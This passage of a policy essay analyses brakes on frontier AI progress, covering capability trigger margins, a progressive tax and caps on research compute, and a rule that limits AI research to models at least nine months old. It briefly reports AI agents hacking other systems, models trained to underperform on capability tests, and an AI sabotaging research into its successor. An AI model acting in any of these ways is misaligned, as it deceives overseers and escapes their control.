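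The faster pace shortens warning times. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear as loss enters the range from 0.70 to 0.68, but does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A developer would take about 11 months to cross that range at the old pace, but less than seven weeks at the new one.

The faster pace may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then released the backlog at once. If so, the fast phase would end when the backlog ran out, just as a worker who receives two years of back pay looks like a high earner for only a few months.

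Two other measures, the ECI and METR's MCI index, have not broken trend in the same way, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of a METR research note. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text as they work on a problem.

Loss also misses a lot of progress. Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4 almost three years earlier, although it was far more capable. A brake tied to loss would hardly have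 responded to that improvement.

Comparing companies is harder still. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic splits each word into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token for the same quality of prediction. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that the set of test code was small, as OpenAI admits. The 7.1 figure is therefore a weak basis for predicting the next speed of progress, though it is a good reason not to write one fixed speed into a law.

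### Incomes jump too

The other half of the comparison is also too simple. In *What Do Data on Millions of U.S. Workers Reveal about Lifecycle Earnings Dynamics?* (2021), Fatih Guvenen and colleagues used US Social Security records to study how individual pay changes. Most workers' earnings hardly change in a given year, but a small minority have very large gains or losses. These extreme changes are much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

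An income tax adjusts to such jumps easily. Under the schedule used earlier, with a rate of 10 percent up to $50,000 and 40 percent above it, a worker whose income doubles from $60,000 to $120,000 sees her after-tax income rise by 71 percent. The tax office doesn't have to predict the promotion, because her employer can withhold more tax from her first larger payslip. A jump in AI capability is dangerous mainly because safeguards can take months to build, and some of the harm done in the meantime can't be undone.

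A tax system also averages over many people. If each person's income varied independently, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical size of a change) of 50 percent a year, the average of *N* equal incomes would vary by 50 percent divided by the square root of *N*. That is 22 percent for five people and 0.005 percent for 100 million. Promotions and dismissals therefore largely cancel out across a country, leaving the changes that people share, such as a recession, which a stabiliser is meant to damp.

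Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so one company's breakthrough can change the trend for the whole industry. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the ECI trend by company. The industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once and then took the lead, so the industry's trend followed OpenAI first and Anthropic later.

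Even a single company's trend can be hard to read. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that the data fit quite well with a jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had rejected the view that there was only a jump. With so few models, a single release can change whether a graph seems to show a jump, faster progress or both.

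Danger depends on the most capable model rather than the average one, so adding developers would not smooth progress at the frontier the way adding taxpayers smooths revenue. If each developer had an independent 10 percent chance of a breakthrough in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 27 percent with three developers and 65 percent with ten. Some breakthroughs would only help a weaker company catch up, but when one did raise the frontier, slow progress at other companies would not offset it.

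### How far below the danger to set the trigger

A capability rule can allow for fast growth and jumps if its trigger is far enough below the dangerous level. This margin depends on how often testers examine models and how long safeguards take to prepare.

In the worst case, testers find a model just below the trigger. It keeps improving for *T* months until the next test, which finds it above the trigger. The developer then needs *P* months to prepare the safeguards, and capability continues to grow in the meantime. If capability doubles every *d* months, it will have grown by a factor of 2^((*T* + *P*)/*d*) since the first test. If it also jumps by a factor of *J* at some point, the total margin has to be

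margin = *J* × 2^((*T* + *P*)/*d*)

If capability doubles every 4 months, tests run every 4 months and preparation takes 6 months, growth alone requires a margin of 2^(10/4), or about 5.7, so the trigger has to be at about 18 percent of the dangerous level. A fourfold jump in capability raises the margin to about 23 and lowers the trigger to just over 4 percent.

| Doubling time | Time between tests | Preparation | Margin without a jump | Margin with a fourfold jump |
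|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4 months | 6 months | 2.7 | 11 |
| 4 months | 4 months | 6 months | 5.7 | 23 |
| 3.5 months | 4 months | 6 months | 7.2 | 29 |
| 4 months | 1 month | 6 months | 3.4 | 13 |
| 4 months | 4 months | 1 month | 2.4 | 10 |

The doubling times in the table are for METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the measure's creators, puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every 7 months, but that it has doubled about every 3.5 months for more recent models.

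That revision shows how a fixed margin can fail. Suppose a legislature had assumed a doubling time of 7 months and adopted a margin of 2.7. At the faster pace, a model would use up the margin in 5 months. If testers took 4 of those months to notice that it had passed the trigger, the developer would have 1 month left to do work that takes 6.

Stopping development at the trigger would reduce the required margin, because capability would not grow while safeguards were being prepared. The margin would only have to cover growth between tests and any jump, so it would fall from 5.7 to 2, or from 23 to 8 with a fourfold jump. This is the argument for pairing a capability threshold with something like a stock-market halt, as OpenAI's framework did on paper for its Critical level. The halt has to last until the safeguards work.

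The formula also assumes that tests measure capability correctly. If testers typically elicit only half of a model's true capability, the margin has to double again, from 23 to 45. Nobody knows the right value for *J*. The fourfold jump is an illustration, and a sixteenfold jump would require a margin of about 91.

### The cost of triggering early

If the jump never comes, a low trigger imposes the burden of safeguards months before they are needed. With a margin of 23 and a doubling time of 4 months, a model following the trend passes the trigger 18 months before it becomes dangerous. Testers notice within 4 months and the safeguards take another 6 months to prepare, so they are in place 8 to 12 months early. Without an allowance for a jump, they would be in place at most 4 months early.

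Those extra months are tolerable for some safeguards. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra, for example, is expensive but leaves the model usable. A developer that stopped all work on a model for the same period could lose its lead. The allowance for jumps therefore makes more sense for a duty to test more often or prepare safeguards than for a long halt.

By the time the leading company reached the dangerous level, the trigger would also cover every company up to 18 months behind it. Some of them might never build a dangerous model, and a small company might find six months of security work harder to pay for than the leader did.

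Early triggers are also politically vulnerable. For most of a year, officials would enforce costly safeguards against a danger that no model yet posed, and developers could cite the lack of incidents as evidence that the rule was excessive. Banks made a similar argument before Congress raised the asset threshold in 2018.

Better preparation is a cheaper way to gain time. In the table, cutting preparation from six months to one gains more time than testing every month instead of every four. A rule could require developers to build and rehearse the next level of safeguards in advance, and leave running them, which is more expensive, for a later trigger.

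### What "twice as capable" means

All these margins require a ratio scale for capability, on which it makes sense to call one model twice as capable as another. Most AI scores lack such a scale, unlike income, which has a true zero and for which $40,000 buys twice as much as $20,000.

Epoch AI scaled the index it built from mathematics tests so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. Setting those scores at 0 and 20 would have given the same predictions, so a trigger at a fifth of some score would be meaningless, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The margin has to be a number of points. For example, dprkay takes METR's trend for Anthropic's models to be 29 points a year, so ten months of testing and preparation would require a margin of 24 points, plus an allowance for a jump. Even then, 10 points near the bottom of the scale may not represent the same gain in ability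 as 10 points near the top.

Pass rates have a different problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Zero Energy was zero, so GPT-6 Astra's can't be expressed as a multiple of it. Once a model succeeds, testers can measure the cost of an attack in dollars, which can be compared as a ratio. GPT-6 Astra's median cost was 2.6 times GPT-6.2 Astra's, although both models always succeeded. But testers can measure this cost only after a model has gained the ability, which is too late for an early trigger.

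METR's time horizon comes closest to what the formula needs, since a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. If the danger began at tasks that take an expert 160 hours, the trigger would be 28 hours with a margin of 5.7 and about 7 hours with a margin of 23. But danger may not double when task length does. Going from one hour to two might make little difference to an attacker, while going from 80 to 160 might make a complete attack possible. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

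Regulators could avoid the ratio scale by stating the margin in time. In the main example, testing and preparation take ten months, and a fourfold jump, or two doublings, adds another eight. The rule would then require developers to begin preparing 18 months before they expect a model to become dangerous. The rule would no longer depend on how many times more capable the dangerous model was, but someone would have to forecast when it would arrive and revise the date whenever the pace of progress changed.

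## A progressive tax and a cap on research compute

Computing power is easier to measure than capability, and a company's use of it can fall as well as rise. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero (2026) proposes taxing the compute that companies spend on AI research. The tax rate would rise with use, as income tax rates rise with income, and no company could use more than a fixed amount. Calero is not sure that slowing AI down is desirable now or ever will be, but wants governments to have a workable brake ready in case they need one.

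### Three limits on a company's research

A company would pay no tax on research compute below a threshold. Above it, the company would pay tax on each further unit, at a marginal rate that rose with its total use. A cap set above that threshold would limit how much research compute a company could use in a year, whatever it was willing to pay. A separate cap would limit the compute in any single training run.

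Most compute rules, including the EU's, count only the compute behind a particular model. Calero says final training runs use only about a tenth of a company's research compute, a figure based mainly on one estimate for one company in one year. The rest goes on experiments, synthetic data and other research, where companies make most of their algorithmic progress. A limit on the total would therefore slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as the growth of models. Calero would count every FLOP, including failed runs, which the EU's count leaves out.

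The cap on single runs is a backstop. Without it, a company could put its whole yearly allowance into one run, perhaps ten times as large as usual, and gain capability from scale alone. The limit on total research would do little about that at first, because its benefits come only in the medium to long term.

A company could earn a higher research cap by making a safety case that the authorities approved. Safety work would then have a direct commercial reward, although someone would have to judge each case. Calero also proposes a separate tax on deployed AI to slow job losses.

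### Prices and quantities

Calero uses the tax for harms that grow smoothly with the pace of AI, such as institutions having too little time to adapt, and the caps for harms that rise abruptly past a threshold, such as losing control of an AI system. The reasoning goes back to Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities*, which asked whether a regulator should set a price for an activity or fix its amount.

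If the regulator knew how much each company would lose by using less compute, it could choose either a tax or a cap, because for every cap there would be a tax that led companies to use the same amount. In practice the regulator does not know this, so it has to choose between a tax, which fixes the price of another unit but leaves the amount used uncertain, and a cap, which fixes the amount at an uncertain cost to the company.

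Suppose a company would use 80 units of research compute if its research were going slowly and 120 if it were going well, and the regulator can't tell which. Each $1 of tax per unit reduces use by one unit.

| Rule | Use if research is going slowly | Use if research is going well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 120 |
| Tax of $40 per unit | 40 | 80 |
| Cap of 60 units | 60 | 60 |

If every unit does $40 of harm to other people, the tax results in the right amount of compute use in both cases, because the company uses a unit only if it is worth more than the harm. The cap allows 20 units too many when research is going slowly and blocks 20 worthwhile units when it is going well.

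Now suppose compute does no harm up to 70 units and causes a catastrophe beyond that. The cap is safe in both cases, but the tax lets the company exceed 70 units when research is going well. A tax of $50 would keep the company to 70 units when research is going well, but would needlessly cut its use to 30 when it isn't.

Weitzman's approximate formula for the advantage of a tax over a cap is

advantage = σ² × (*C″* + *B″*) / (2 × *C″*²)

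The regulated good here is restraint, meaning compute that the company gives up. σ² is the regulator's uncertainty about the cost of giving up another unit, measured as a variance. *C″* is how fast that cost rises with further restraint, and *B″*, which is zero or negative, is how fast the benefit of another unit changes. If every unit of compute does the same harm, *B″* is zero and the tax is better than the cap. In the example, σ² is 400 and *C″* is 1, so the tax is better by $200. Near a threshold where harm rises sharply, *B″* is large and negative, and the cap is better.

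Weitzman's example of a cliff is a rescue that needs a certain number of flights. A government should order the flights, because offering a price might attract too few planes, which could be disastrous. Climate change is closer to the smooth case. Newell and Pizer found in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that a price on greenhouse gases would have several times the expected net benefit of a limit on emissions.

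Two further results in Weitzman's paper favour caps for AI. Taxes gain an advantage when there are many independent producers, since under a single price the producers that can cut back most cheaply do most of the cutting, but only a few companies develop frontier AI. The basic formula also assumes that the regulator's uncertainty about costs is unrelated to its uncertainty about harm. A research breakthrough could violate that assumption by making compute both more valuable to the company and more dangerous to everyone else. The company would then pay the tax and use more compute just as it became more dangerous. In such cases, Weitzman wrote, a fixed quantity "has better properties as a stabilizer". Calero makes a similar exception for feedback loops in which AI speeds up AI research.

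Weitzman compared only a single price with a single quantity because both are simple, but noted that a two-tiered price was also possible. Calero's schedule goes further, with a price that rises as harm grows and a cap before the suspected cliff.

Another way to combine the two is cap-and-trade, in which a government fixes the total and companies buy and sell permits. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) explores this as a way to reward efficient AI, and lists a tax on each company's FLOPs among the simpler alternatives. Calero doubts that trading suits safety, because a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever a company emits it, but a FLOP used for frontier research is more dangerous than one used at a start-up. Trading could move compute from start-ups to frontier research.

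### A stepped alternative

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of recommendations addressed to Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, sorts AI development into three tiers. Developers would carry on as before below a "danger threshold", which Miotti does not quantify. Above it, they would first have to convince a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, only a new international institution called MAGIC could develop AI.

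These thresholds apply to each AI system separately. A developer that satisfied the regulator could train a hundred models with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each and never trigger the moratorium, although the total would be 90 times the threshold. Calero's tax and yearly cap would count the compute used for all hundred.

But unlike a tax, the middle tier can stop a rich developer. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes, warn that a company may treat a tax as a fee and carry on as long as that is profitable. In the middle tier, a developer could not pay instead of providing the evidence that Miotti asks for. Miotti concedes that experts do not yet know how to produce such evidence, so the middle tier might amount to a second ban.

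MAGIC would also update the thresholds as algorithms improved. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, the moratorium threshold would have to fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 2.9 × 10^23 after one year and 2.3 × 10^22 after three to keep stopping models of the same ability. Miotti gives no formula for these updates, so each one would need a decision.

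### What a larger budget buys

Suppose compute costs $1 per unit. The first 10 units a year are untaxed. The next 20 carry a 50 percent tax, so they cost $1.50 each, and any further units carry a 200 percent tax, so they cost $3 each.

A company with a research budget of $40 spends $10 on the first 10 units and $30 on the next 20, which gives it 30 units. If its budget rises to $130, the extra $90 buys another 30 units. The budget has grown 3.25-fold, but the company's compute has only doubled.

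| Research budget | Units without the tax | Units with the tax | Tax paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10 | 10 | $0 |
| $40 | 40 | 30 | $10 |
| $130 | 130 | 60 | $70 |
| $400 | 400 | 150 | $250 |
| $1,300 | 1,300 | 450 | $850 |

The tax damps growth in compute less as budgets grow, as happens under an income tax with a fixed top rate. A tenfold rise in budget from $40 to $400 raises compute fivefold, while a tenfold rise from $130 to $1,300 raises it 7.5-fold. A hard cap solves this problem. With a cap of 80 units, a company would reach the limit at a budget of $190 and could not buy more compute with a larger one.

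Better algorithms weaken both the tax and the cap. If researchers find a method that needs half as much compute, the company's 60 units do the work of 120, almost as much as the 130 units it could have bought without the tax before the discovery. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, they halve the compute needed in less than seven months. The tax would still limit research, because without it the company could now do the work of 260 units. But anyone who set the rates to keep research near its original level would have to reset them.

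Algorithms might also improve more slowly if companies had less compute for experiments. In the model used by *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. A 3.25-fold rise is 1.7 doublings, and the tax in the example reduces that to one doubling. If the time horizon had been doubling every 4 months, it would then double about every 6.8 months.

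That result assumes the slowdown affects all the research that matters. Companies also learn from published work and from each other, so Calero suggests that the whole field might need a cap as well.

### Budgets that outgrow the tax

Companies will pay more for research compute as AI becomes more valuable. If the company's budget doubled from $130 to $260, the top tax rate would have to rise from 200 percent to about 633 percent to hold the company to 60 units.

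Calero sees some benefit in this weakness. A tax lets research grow as its value rises, so less pressure builds up against the tax than would against a fixed cap. But the tax also becomes a weaker brake as the technology becomes more powerful. The government could make the rates rise automatically with companies' research spending, though this would bring back some of the pressure.

Cheaper chips would also weaken the tax if it were a percentage of the price. Suppose the price of compute fell by half. With a budget of $130, the company could then buy about 103 units, up from 60. If the tax were instead fixed at 50 cents or $2 per unit, depending on the tax bracket, the company could buy only 72. A charge per FLOP is therefore a better brake than a sales tax on computing services.

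### Overhang

Calero rejects a six-month pause mainly because it would gain time now rather than during the "critical window", the later period when AI is approaching a danger and preparation is especially useful. An overhang from the pause could even shorten that window.

Suppose capability doubles every four months and the window spans two doublings, or eight months. If a pause ended just before the window and progress then ran at double speed to catch up, AI would pass through the window in four months. The pause would have delayed the danger slightly but halved the most useful time. A brake that halved the pace inside the window would stretch it to 16 months.

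It is uncertain how fully AI would catch up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities. Either a company that resumes large training runs returns to the curve it would have followed without the pause, or it continues at its earlier rate and stays behind by the length of the pause. AI Impacts expects the result to fall somewhere in between.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* replies that we should not expect capabilities to catch up quickly and fully, and that a pause still gains time if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during it. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found no precedents, which is a reason to doubt the most dramatic forecasts, though few technologies have had inputs that improve as fast as AI's.

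A long restriction might even reduce the overhang it creates. Chipmakers learn by producing, so lower demand for AI chips would eventually slow their progress. But Calero notes that AI companies are already short of compute, so demand might not fall below supply. In that case chips would keep improving, though fewer would be sitting unused when the restriction ended.

The overhang matters even if nobody ever lifts the cap, because it makes the cap harder to enforce. At the rates that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors reported in 2024, a given budget goes 3.5 times as far each year. A model that cost $1 billion to train when the cap began would cost about $23 million three years later. Many more companies and governments could then afford to break the cap, and the reward for doing so would be larger.

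Calero would therefore let the caps rise slowly, which releases some of the pressure and allows for uncertainty about when the critical window begins. Calero still thinks a full pause could be right if the danger came without warning, or if preparation took so long that slowing down would not leave enough time.

### Splitting and relabelling

A progressive tax rewards companies for splitting up. In the example, a company with $130 can buy 60 units. If it split into four companies with $32.50 each, they could buy 25 units apiece, or 100 in total. Thirteen companies with $10 each could buy 130 units between them and pay no tax.

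The remedy is to add up the compute of related companies, as California's SB 53 already does with revenue. Companies that had separate owners but shared their results would be harder to deal with. A related weakness is that the caps bind only the leading companies, so smaller rivals can catch up. Calero warns that having more companies at the frontier makes some risks worse.

A company could also describe research as customer service. If the company with 60 units relabelled 30 of them, its tax would fall from $70 to $10. As a rough check, Calero proposes subtracting the compute used for customers from all the compute a company owns. This check fails if the company has inflated the customer figure, so inspectors would also need evidence such as bills or usage records.

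Some uses of compute are hard to classify even when a company is honest. A model might generate text that its developer later uses for training, or help with the company's accounts. Under Calero's principle, compute counts as research if the company controls it and its output benefits research in some way, so the training text would count and the accounting would not. Faivre and Cen argue more generally that most definitions and thresholds for AI are brittle, and that companies can relabel a system or change it slightly to stay outside them.

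The cap on single training runs also helps here, because a company would struggle to disguise one very large run, even if it can scatter thousands of small experiments among its customers' requests.

### Falling behind China

If the United States alone taxed research compute, its companies would slow down and Chinese ones would not. Calero replies that political attitudes may change enough for an international agreement, or that the American lead may grow large enough for the United States to slow down alone. Neither possibility would help a government that had to act immediately with a narrow lead.

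In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, questions the assumption that each country would race whatever the other did. He imagines two countries that could build superintelligent AI. In his illustration, a country faces a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds it first and 60 percent if its rival does, but only 10 percent if neither rushes.

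The country has good reason to rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which could easily outweigh the benefits of winning. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does.

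The numbers are hypothetical, and Carlsmith adds that a government that does not believe in the danger may race anyway. But if both governments took the danger seriously, a tax could help each show that it was holding back, provided inspectors could verify the companies' figures.

Companies could also move their research abroad to avoid a national tax. A government could reduce this risk by taxing its own companies' research compute wherever the chips were, but it could not easily stop investors from backing a foreign company instead.

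### Is a compute tax wasteful?

The economist Brian Albrecht opposes compute taxes altogether. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026) relies mainly on two standard results about raising revenue. The first is that governments should avoid taxing things businesses use to make other things. A tax on compute would raise costs for drug companies, weather forecasters and fraud investigators, and then for their customers. The second is that taxing capital discourages investment, and Albrecht expects workers to bear much of the cost through lower wages.

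Albrecht adds that compute may benefit people who don't pay for it. For example, chipmakers' experience can make chips cheaper for everyone, and other industries can build on advances in AI. If those benefits were large enough, the ideal tax would be negative (a subsidy). He is sceptical of such arguments in practice, though, and concludes only that the case for a tax is not obvious.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood distinguish taxes on hardware from taxes on its use. They treat a tax on chips or data centres as a tax on capital, and would mostly keep it for a distant future in which autonomous AI systems own much of the economy. They are more favourable to taxing the AI services that consumers buy, with exemptions for businesses. Albrecht accepts the distinction but regards a tax on use as an ordinary sales tax.

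Calero's tax falls between these two. It taxes use, so a data centre that served only customers would owe nothing. But it targets AI development, which Korinek and Lockwood would exempt from a tax meant to raise revenue. They say their paper does not analyse taxes meant to change behaviour or reduce harms such as existential risk.

Much of Albrecht's case therefore does not apply to Calero's proposal, which would discourage research on purpose. The weather forecaster would probably fall below the threshold, and the main harm would be a longer wait for better models. Albrecht agrees that a compute tax would slow automation. His argument about unpaid benefits is the more serious challenge, because a tax is worthwhile only if the harm from faster research exceeds its benefits to other people. Nobody has a good estimate of either the harm or the benefits. Faivre and Cen list catastrophic risk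 among the harms that are hardest to price, because its probability and size are both speculative.

Research FLOPs would also be a poor basis for a tax meant to replace lost income tax. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) calls FLOPs an unstable measure of the economic value that AI displaces, and argues for taxing the tokens that models produce instead. But tokens sold to customers are a poor guide to how fast a company is developing its next model, so research FLOPs are better suited to a brake on development.

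### Who sets the rates

Once the rates and caps were in force, much of the system would run by itself. A company's bill would rise and fall each year with its research compute, and nobody would have to test a model to calculate the tax. But officials would have to set the rates and caps, adjust them as algorithms improved, and approve safety cases.

Calero expects a central body to decide how hard to brake and when to ease off. Because such bodies are slow, Calero also considers circuit breakers that would trip automatically at set thresholds. Possible triggers include how much AI raises researchers' productivity, what share of its compute a company uses for internal research, and how fast the Epoch Capabilities Index is rising. An automatic trigger would save time, but a few unusual model releases could trip a breaker tied to the index.

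Another option is to set a schedule in advance, based on a forecast of AI progress. The brake would tighten or loosen on that schedule unless the central body intervened. The forecast could be badly wrong, but officials would have to act only to depart from the schedule, not every time the brake needed to change.

It also matters which institution holds these powers. Weitzman remarked that if an agency sets prices and a legislature sets quantities, the prices will be more flexible but the agency may give in more easily to special interests. In the United States, the tax might be easier to enact than the caps. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while many other bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A later Congress could use the same procedure to cut the rates.

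Calero is undecided about when to create such a system. Starting early with low rates would let officials build the machinery and would make later increases easier to accept. But it would also give a government a powerful tool that it might use when a different one would work better.

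## Rules that slow AI research more when progress is faster

A government that taxed research compute would have to keep raising the rates as algorithms improved and companies' budgets grew. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, suggested a rule that would tighten on its own. Companies could use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The faster AI improved, the further these models would lag behind the frontier.

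The group had already proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, but that plan depended on an international agreement. The US government could carry out the new proposals alone. The group wrote them in about a week, in response to an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies.

### The letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, eventually gathered more than 1,300 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort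 to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter does not ask for a slowdown now or specify what the tools should be. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes two supporters who are more specific. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed the letter, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Samuel Hammond points out that slow human work used to create "automatic buffers" between models, which gave researchers time to examine each model before the next arrived. Fully automated research would remove those buffers.

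OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. On September 12, the four biggest AI developers all supported a slower pace within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic had by then paused some of its training after its AI agents hacked other systems (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The companies made these decisions voluntarily and could reverse them.

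### A pause, then fixed shares of compute

The simplest measure in the AI Futures Project's post is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. They would still earn revenue but have no compute left for training. A company that saw the pause coming could generate training data in advance, and its staff could still make existing models more efficient to run. The group sees a pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

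Training could then resume, but with minimum shares of compute reserved for other uses. A company might have to use at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. It would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, since a friendly customer could otherwise do part of the company's research for it.

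Companies would have to publish everything they do with their safety share because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, and much work is both. A company could still use the share to improve its models, but it would pay the full cost and its rivals would get the results. But it may also keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group would start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it once the publication rules worked.

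A rule that limits AI research to a fixed share of a company's compute resembles a flat tax. Under a 5% limit, a company with 100 units of compute could use 5 to improve its models, and a company with 400 could use 20. The limit cuts research sharply, but research compute still grows as fast as total compute.

A constant cut in pace also adds most of the extra time early. Suppose that without a rule, AI would pass through three stages of capability in 12, 6 and 3 months, and fixed shares halve the pace throughout. The stages then take 24, 12 and 6 months, so only 3 of the 21 months gained come in the last stage. The group considers time at that stage the most valuable, because haste is most dangerous then and more capable AI can help with safety research.

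Officials could respond by changing the shares. The group wants the government to measure capabilities, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index and some private tests, and adjust the minimums to match. To gain 12 months instead of 3 in the last stage of the example, officials would have to cut the pace to a fifth of normal, and do so soon after the stage began, since it lasts only three months. A company might also train its models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this, for instance by fine-tuning the models on research tasks to bring out their full ability.

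### How the nine-month rule tightens by itself

If capability doubles every *d* months, a nine-month-old model has 2^(−9/*d*) times the capability of the newest one. The table applies this formula to the length of task a model can complete.

| Doubling time | Nine-month-old model, relative to the newest | Its task length, if the newest model can manage 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1/2 | 8 hours |
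| 4.5 months | 1/4 | 4 hours |
| 3 months | 1/8 | 2 hours |
| 1.5 months | 1/64 | 15 minutes |

In April, Kokotajlo (2026), who leads the AI Futures Project, estimated that task length was doubling every four months. At that pace, the rule would limit researchers to about a fifth of the frontier task length.

Like the income tax, the rule responds to the overall trend without anyone having to measure it. An auditor checks when a model finished training. The rule also relaxes when progress slows. If the doubling time rose from three months to nine, researchers' tools would rise from an eighth of the frontier level to half of it. If progress stopped for nine months, researchers could use the best model available.

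The effect of a limit on the level of capability would depend on how far the frontier had advanced past it, not on how quickly. The AI Futures Project mentions a version in which companies could not use any model above a fixed score for AI research. Once the frontier was three doublings past that score, researchers would be held to an eighth of the frontier score, whether the doublings had taken nine months or six years. Under the nine-month rule, they would be held to an eighth if the doublings had taken nine months, but to 77 percent if they had taken six years.

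The rule is aimed at a feedback loop in which better models speed up research, which in turn produces better models. Suppose a model with a capability of 1 lets researchers achieve one doubling in nine months, a model with a capability of 2 lets them achieve two, and so on. Without the rule, researchers spend each nine-month period using the best model available at its start, whereas the rule limits them to the best model from nine months before that. For simplicity, both cases begin with one doubling.

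| Month | Capability without the rule | Capability with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 8 | 4 |
| 27 | 2,048 | 16 |

The rule makes a large difference by month 27, but progress still accelerates. Capability doubles once in the second period and twice in the third, and would double four times in the fourth. A progressive tax has a similar effect on an economic boom, taking more when growth is faster without ending the boom.

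The example assumes a very strong feedback loop. If AI contributes little to research, making researchers use older models slows their work only slightly. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself may accept the rule. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors made the same political argument for conditional rules in 2024.

The group also expects the rule to delay the point at which an AI system capable of sabotaging research could shape its successor, and thinks it would probably give the public access to new models before companies used them for research. Companies now seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before release, according to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

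### What the projections assume

The AI Futures Project ran both rules through its own model of AI progress. It assumed that the compute shares would begin at a milestone it calls Automated Coder, when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI. In April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone was mid-2028, and a colleague's was mid-2030. The group also assumed that published safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so the effective share for capabilities was 10 percent.

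Both rules lengthened the period after the milestone. The nine-month rule allowed faster progress than the compute shares at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones, which is closer to what the group wants. The group still considers both rules worse than a well-run system based directly on risk.

These projections depend heavily on how much automation speeds up research, which is disputed. Fist and Khan, who wrote before OpenAI published its loss figures in November, found the evidence unclear on whether automation affects overall progress. Shortages of compute or diminishing returns could offset the extra research effort. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* reaches the same view, although it finds good evidence that automation itself is advancing quickly.

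Fist and Khan still want the government to prepare, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres. They propose setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and encouraging companies to move resources from that work into safety and useful applications.

### Gaps in the nine-month rule

Developers often keep training a model after its first release, so it may have no clear finishing date. A reader raised this problem in the comments on the AI Futures Project's post. If every update restarted the clock, a company that fixed a security flaw couldn't use the model for research for another nine months. If updates didn't count, a company could declare a basic version finished and add most of the model's ability later. The law would need to limit how much further training a model could have without restarting the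 clock, and companies would have a reason to stay just under that limit.

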